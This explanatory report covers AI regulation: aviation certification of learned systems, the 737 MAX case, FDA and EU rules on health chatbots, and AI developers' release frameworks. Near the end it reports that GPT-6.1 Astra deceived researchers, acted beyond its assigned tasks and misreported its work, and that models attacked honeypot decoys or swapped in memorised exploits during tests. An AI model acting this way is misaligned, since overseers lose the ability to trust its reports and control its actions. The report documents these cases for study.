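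Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor information among the conditions that could cause a model to make mistakes. Developers need to establish the limits within which the model works and show that the aircraft stays safe outside them. High average accuracy isn't enough, because a traffic detector could score well overall and still miss most gliders against snow.

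Another approach is to surround the network with conventional software that checks its outputs and switches to a simpler backup if they look unsafe. The FAA is studying this approach under the name runtime assurance. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. A plausible answer is that the backup may be able to keep the aircraft level but not to fly an efficient route. The checker also has to recognise bad outputs, which is easy when the network commands a turn beyond a fixed limit but hard when it fails to detect another aircraft.

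### Learned and learning systems

The FAA separates learned AI, which developers train beforehand and then freeze, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. A developer can test a learned system before it flies and then monitor it in service. It may collect flight data and train an improved version, but that version needs its own safety assurance before use. This limits how often the developer can update it. (The FDA's change control plans deal with a similar problem by letting makers agree some updates in advance.)

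A learning system may change between one flight and the next, so nobody can check every version. It could adapt to misleading data and become less safe than when the FAA approved it. The FAA suggests that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and treats them as a low-priority research topic.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems because they are performance-based. The designer must show that equipment does its job and that its failures are tolerable, however it works inside. The FAA lacks detailed guidance on how to show this for learned systems and plans to develop it gradually, beginning with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Applicants agree criteria with the FAA for each project, and the agency hopes to turn the results into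 general guidance. In 2024 it thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

The roadmap also requires FAA staff to treat AI as a computer or an algorithm and to avoid describing it as a colleague or a copilot. The FAA reasons that such language blurs who is responsible for safe operation. It wants responsibility to stay with the designer, and it wants pilots to understand how the equipment can malfunction without expecting it to fail the way a person would.

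### European rules and a joint standard

EASA groups AI applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. At Level 2, people and AI work together, and the system may make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 warning system could still need strict assurance if pilots relied on it to avoid a crash.

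In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI, partly to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June EASA proposed wider technical guidance, which it says also covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The guidance is exploratory, so it doesn't open a route to certifying an aircraft without a pilot.

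Engineers still need an agreed method for showing that a particular component is acceptable. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing one, ARP6983/ED-324. Its members described a draft to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. Developers would still grade the possible failures first, and couldn't use the standard for a component that needed more than Level C, which excludes any network whose failure alone could destroy the aircraft. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee has assigned to separate groups.

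The limit at Level C is sensible, given how little experience anyone has with these methods. Level C is also roughly where the amount of testing required becomes manageable, though the committee didn't give that as its reason.

Progress has been slow. A first vote at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE's study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

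### Has anyone certified a learned component?

The best-known candidate is PilotEye, a camera system for small aircraft from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne. A neural network looks for birds, gliders, drones and other aircraft that may not broadcast their position, and the system alerts the pilot when it detects one. It works alongside existing traffic warnings and is a Level 1 system in EASA's terms. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean was developing the system to design assurance Level C, the level for software whose failure would reduce safety margins and add to the pilot's work.

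Avidyne applied to the FAA to certify PilotEye in December 2021, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, and EASA has been reviewing the system in parallel. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. PilotEye was still under review in October 2025, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and it is unclear whether it has been certified since.

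The FAA's roadmap also mentions ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system for airliners, as an existing use of machine learning. Its designers used a computer to optimise its advice over a huge number of simulated encounters, then stored the results in fixed tables for use on board. This is a useful precedent for accepting behaviour that nobody wrote by hand. However, engineers can't inspect a neural network entry by entry as they can a table, so ACAS X doesn't settle whether neural networks should be accepted.

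I would therefore be cautious about any claim that aviation has solved the problem.

In July 2026, *Military & Aerospace Electronics* reported that AI supported many commercial operations but did not yet meet the standards for safety-critical roles. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

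### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software can also pass certification with a fatal flaw. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. An early version acted only if a separate measurement of the forces on the aircraft also indicated that it should. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed that second condition and let the program move the tail about four times as far each time it activated.

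Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That grade allowed the company to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule against single failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor and the many alarms it would set off. The software met its requirements, so more careful checking of the code would not have exposed the mistake in grading.

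On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, led the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA then told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, although FAA analysts estimated that without one about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other authorities had done so.

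American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, and the FAA had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing's staff. This saves the FAA from hiring thousands more engineers, and the company's engineers usually know the aircraft best. But they are paid by a company that has deadlines to meet. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments, which made the system's importance hard to see. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

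The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stops working if they disagree. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to train for the failure in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Companies face penalties for putting improper pressure on those employees. Before the FAA delegates the review of critical features of large aircraft, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots. The FAA's 2024 circular, which carries out another part of the Act, emphasises that applicants should document how systems can fail and how quickly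 pilots would respond. Congress left delegation in place, and manufacturers may still count on pilots to deal with a failure if this doesn't take exceptional skill or strength.

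## Why can a general-purpose chatbot give medical advice without approval?

Medical and aviation authorities examine products that have a defined purpose. A traffic detector detects other aircraft, and IDx-DR detects one eye disease. A general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose, which is the main reason its developer can offer it to the public without a medical regulator's approval.

### The intended-use rule

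The FDA's authority depends on intended use, so a maker's stated purpose matters more than what the product can do. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for help with almost anything, so ChatGPT has stayed outside the medical device rules even though users describe chest pain to it and ask what is wrong. If a company sold the same model to clinics as a tool for diagnosing chest pain, that product would be a device. A commentator in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* could not imagine the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, but could imagine it regulating a similar product for clinicians.

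The rule also separates a medical product from the model inside it. The FDA accepts that a generative AI device may send queries to a model that isn't itself a medical device. In that case, the maker of the finished product has to seek permission, not the company that trained the model.

A disclaimer is only part of the evidence of what a maker intends. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two students at Harvard, the FDA can also consider how a company designed and distributes a product and what it knows about how customers actually use it. The FDA therefore has some room to decide that a chatbot is a device whatever its developer says, but it has left products like ChatGPT alone.

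### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that explain the limits of its device rules. Commissioner Marty Makary said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The FDA did not ask for public comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger considered unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies what the FDA is likely to enforce.

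The first document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), concerns software that helps people make decisions about a patient's care. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
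- It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the judgement to that person.
- The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA staff explained at a public meeting in March that a large language model can meet the last condition if it lets the professional check the reasons for its suggestions, as recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet this condition because the professional has too little time to check. People also tend to trust automated suggestions too much, and the FDA thinks hurrying makes this worse.

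Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some companies and politicians complained that the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, added conditions Congress never wrote. In 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a professional one recommendation instead of a list. It still thinks such software fails the third condition, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

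The FDA states that software is a device if it supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers, so the developer of a consumer chatbot can't use the exclusion for decision support. The developer has to argue instead that it doesn't intend the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, or that the product only promotes a healthy lifestyle.

The second document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers lifestyle products. The FDA doesn't intend to examine whether these are devices if they pose little risk and their makers limit their claims. A maker may mention a chronic disease only in cautious terms, for example by claiming that healthy habits "may help living well with" it. Small changes to a claim or a feature can change whether a product falls under FDA oversight, as these examples from the two documents show.

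| Product the FDA would leave alone | Change that would bring it under the device rules |
|---|---|
| An app tracks sleep, work and exercise, which its maker claims may help people live well with anxiety | The maker claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| A program estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor, using weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | The program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
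| A program drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for a professional to revise | The program analyses the scan itself |

In the first example, the same software could need approval in one case and not in the other. Wearable devices show how fine the distinctions can be. A wristband sold as a fitness product may report blood pressure without approval if its maker has validated the readings. It may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the usual range, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

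Each of these products has a fixed function, so its maker can decide in advance whether it will be a regulated device. A chatbot can switch between device and non-device functions several times in one conversation. The FDA lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and exercise as a device, but anyone can ask a general chatbot to do the same calculation. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within the FDA's rules for software that isn't a device. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would need authorisation. The models are old now, but the experiment shows why instructing a model is a weak way to keep a product to its stated purpose.

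### The same logic in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest product rules on high-risk systems, whose providers have to manage risks, document the system and arrange for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs a safety assessment by an outside organization (a notified body) under EU law, as most diagnostic software does. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

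A chatbot that answers a parent's health question at home usually fits neither description. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents establish the intended purpose, much as a maker's claims do in the United States. However, the purpose can change after the sale. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, the hospital takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system.

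Those duties haven't started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, and the AI Act has other rules for developers of general-purpose models.

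A company that adapts a general model for a medical task has to meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires it to identify the product's risks and estimate how serious they are. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes how poorly this requirement suits a model that keeps its general abilities after specialisation. The company has to account for what the model might do outside the medical task, which is hard to list. A developer that makes no medical claim avoids this work, so the rules are harder on a company that is open about its medical purpose.

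### How many people ask chatbots about their health?

OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week were asking it about health and wellness. These are the company's own counts, and "wellness" may include questions about diet and exercise as well as symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) cites surveys which found that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, which would be more than 40 million people.

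Developers have begun to make products for these users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments, but that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic let some Claude users connect their health records the same month. Amazon also has a health chatbot, which the Petrie-Flom Center distinguishes from ChatGPT Health because Amazon's is tied to a regulated health care provider.

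### What happened when people used chatbots for medical decisions

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and has to decide what to do. They agreed on the right choice for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could be relevant.

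The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

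The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model answered correctly alone, and the last column shows how often it mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Chose the right level of care alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
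|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

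Much of the models' knowledge did not reach the participants' answers. To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, mentioning an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants were only slightly better at picking out the right ones. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

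The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because doctors had written the scenarios and included the details that mattered. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might notice more or describe it differently. But users did not cause all of the errors, since even with the full scenario, the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average.

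Companies often use medical exam questions to show that a model is safe for health advice. Bean and colleagues found that these scores did not predict how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Patients simulated by another language model did better than real participants, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the real ones. Because benchmarks alone would have missed this problem, the FDA has reason to insist on tests with real users when it considers chatbots for patients.

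All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. A newer model might ask better questions and give more consistent advice, but the trial can't show whether it does, and higher exam scores wouldn't be enough to show that either.

### Triage by ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January. They wrote 60 medical cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor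 within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

Only some of the 60 cases were emergencies, so the 52% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The researchers also wrote the messages themselves, and a real patient might have mentioned something else or asked a follow-up question. Still, the result is worrying because the product often gave the wrong advice even with complete information. The result applies to ChatGPT Health as it was in early 2026, and the newer models OpenAI has since released could do better or worse on the same cases.

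### The best evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that these models can improve care comes from clinics, where a professional decides what to do with the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI staff helped run the study, so it would be good to have an independent team repeat it.

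Results with professionals have varied. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. None of this research shows that patients benefit from using a chatbot without a clinician. The Nairobi tool worked with notes from a clinician who knew what to ask and could ignore a bad warning. A patient at home may not know what to ask or which warnings to ignore.

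### Does the gap leave patients unprotected?

The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that the FDA should already be regulating ChatGPT Health. According to the article, OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their illnesses, and it built a health product without effective barriers to using it for diagnosis. Since the FDA may consider a product's design and known uses, it could conclude that OpenAI intends the product for diagnosis despite the disclaimer. The article also argues that chatbots are riskier than health websites because their answers draw on the user's own records and so seem more reliable. People with little money have the most reason to believe a chatbot that tells them they don't need a doctor.

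The legal argument for regulation as a medical device is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ChatGPT. A company that invites people to upload their medical records and ask about their test results has a medical subject in mind, and the FDA already considers software that gives patients medical recommendations to be a device. But a company can fail to prevent a medical use without intending it. If knowing about the use were enough, the FDA would also have to regulate internet search engines, which people have consulted about their symptoms for decades.

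The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) took the opposite side in an article mainly about mental health. It argued that general-purpose chatbots don't offer a clinical relationship or a personalised diagnosis, and that their developers are already adding safeguards. For example, OpenAI consulted mental health professionals so that ChatGPT would recognise distress and direct people to in-person care, and Anthropic is working with ThroughLine, a crisis support company. The point about personalised diagnosis is harder to defend for a product OpenAI launched a month after the article appeared, which reads a user's own records.

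A better argument against requiring approval is that many people have no doctor to ask. If general chatbots were regulated as medical devices, their developers would have to prove them safe and effective for an enormous range of questions and control every later change. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that existing models probably don't meet the rules for medical devices. Developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse medical questions. Someone who can't afford an appointment would then lose a free explanation of a blood test or a warning that two medicines shouldn't be taken together.

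The answer depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot. In the British trial, most of the control group used a search engine or what they already knew, and the group did at least as well as the chatbot users. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the 2024 models help people with new symptoms make better decisions, and little evidence that they lead people to choose a worse level of care. It did not test whether chatbots help people understand a diagnosis they already have or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI advertises these uses, and they may be where chatbots help most.

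Regulators could also treat dedicated health products differently from general chatbots. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before a company offers a model to the public for health care. That requirement would be manageable for a product like ChatGPT Health, because its developer has chosen the subject and knows roughly what people will ask. But many of its users could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

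## How do developers decide to hold a model back?

The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Lawmakers have since introduced some legal duties related to these frameworks. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the companies still set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them.

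### From a named danger to a decision

A developer starts by naming a danger, such as a novice making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter measures apply, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, judges whether they are strong enough, and decides who may use the model.

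OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

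The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how a developer arrives at a rating. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, so it tests the model on laboratory problems and compares its scores with experts' scores. The figures below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model.

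| Test | Expert score used as the threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, which would otherwise look like ignorance. Astra passed two of the thresholds before this adjustment and three after it. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, though two of the tests may now be so easy that they no longer distinguish recent models. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. OpenAI set three of the Critical ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside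 experts, and it admitted that this was difficult.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. Company leaders then accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions under the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These powers give the trust more influence over how closely outsiders examine a decision, but do not let it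 veto a release.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Early versions of Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach the next threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

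Anthropic argues that some precautions only make sense if competitors take them too. If one company stops while the others continue, dangerous models still get built, and the company that cared most about safety falls behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy turns some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It also promised regular Risk Reports covering all its released models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals.

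The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The employee also conceded that people had easily got the impression that the company would pause on its own if necessary, and that the company was responsible for this. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

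A pause by one company might well achieve little, but that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made its commitment to pause, and such a promise is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This allows a pause but doesn't require one, so nobody can hold the company to it. The policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

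### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back a model anyway. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic held the model back because it could find and exploit software flaws. Its researchers gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, asked it to look for vulnerabilities, and let it run on its own. They reported that it found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

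An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something such as take control of the machine. Writing one often takes an expert days or weeks. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, to write exploits for known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. The researchers had left out some of Firefox's other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

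Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability had come with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Maintainers had yet to fix the vast majority of the flaws the model had found. A general release would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time, and attackers can often exploit a flaw before defenders can install the fix everywhere. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time and to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model first. This is the best-known case of a company withholding a model, but Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for such decisions, had not required it.

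AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, soon questioned how unusual the model was. It isolated the code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and ran it through smaller, cheaper models, some with open weights. All eight models it tried, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A small open-weight model also worked out most of the reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw.

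This is good evidence that the ability to recognise a flaw in a short piece of suspicious code was already common in April 2026, and that withholding one model could not make it rare again. But AISLE had done the searching for the models. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. False alarms were a problem for the small models, several of which still reported the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE showed them the repaired code. AISLE argued that a well-designed system around a small model could do the searching and checking. That may be right, but its test of isolated code did not demonstrate it. The test also did not have the small models build working exploits.

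The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure how the model would do against an alert security team, but the result suggests that it was well ahead of other models at carrying an attack through. Anthropic's case for withholding the model is therefore much stronger when based on its ability to exploit flaws than on its ability to find them.

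### GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, in early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

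A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but it had probably seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used one it had memorized instead. OpenAI then tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after its training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In tests led by security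 experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. Everyone uses the same model, but it refuses advanced cyber requests from most users, and separate programs monitor for misuse. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work from the start, and OpenAI planned to add more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

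OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model than Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, but it relies on the safeguards working. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In normal use, an attacker who got past the refusals would also have to get past the other safeguards. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

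### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests the model did not follow instructions reliably, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), an article based on a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

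Vetting users would not have solved this problem. The case also shows that good conduct in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested it on very hard hacking tasks with a honeypot, a decoy that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that not failing in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign.

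OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November 2026. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers can use it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is the first public OpenAI model rated High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The product line was therefore delayed by less than two months, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher danger rating than GPT-6 Astra.

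### How far can anyone trust the tests?

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better instructions, further training or more time could bring out abilities that its testers missed. Testers may also leave out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had done this, though it thought the effect was small.

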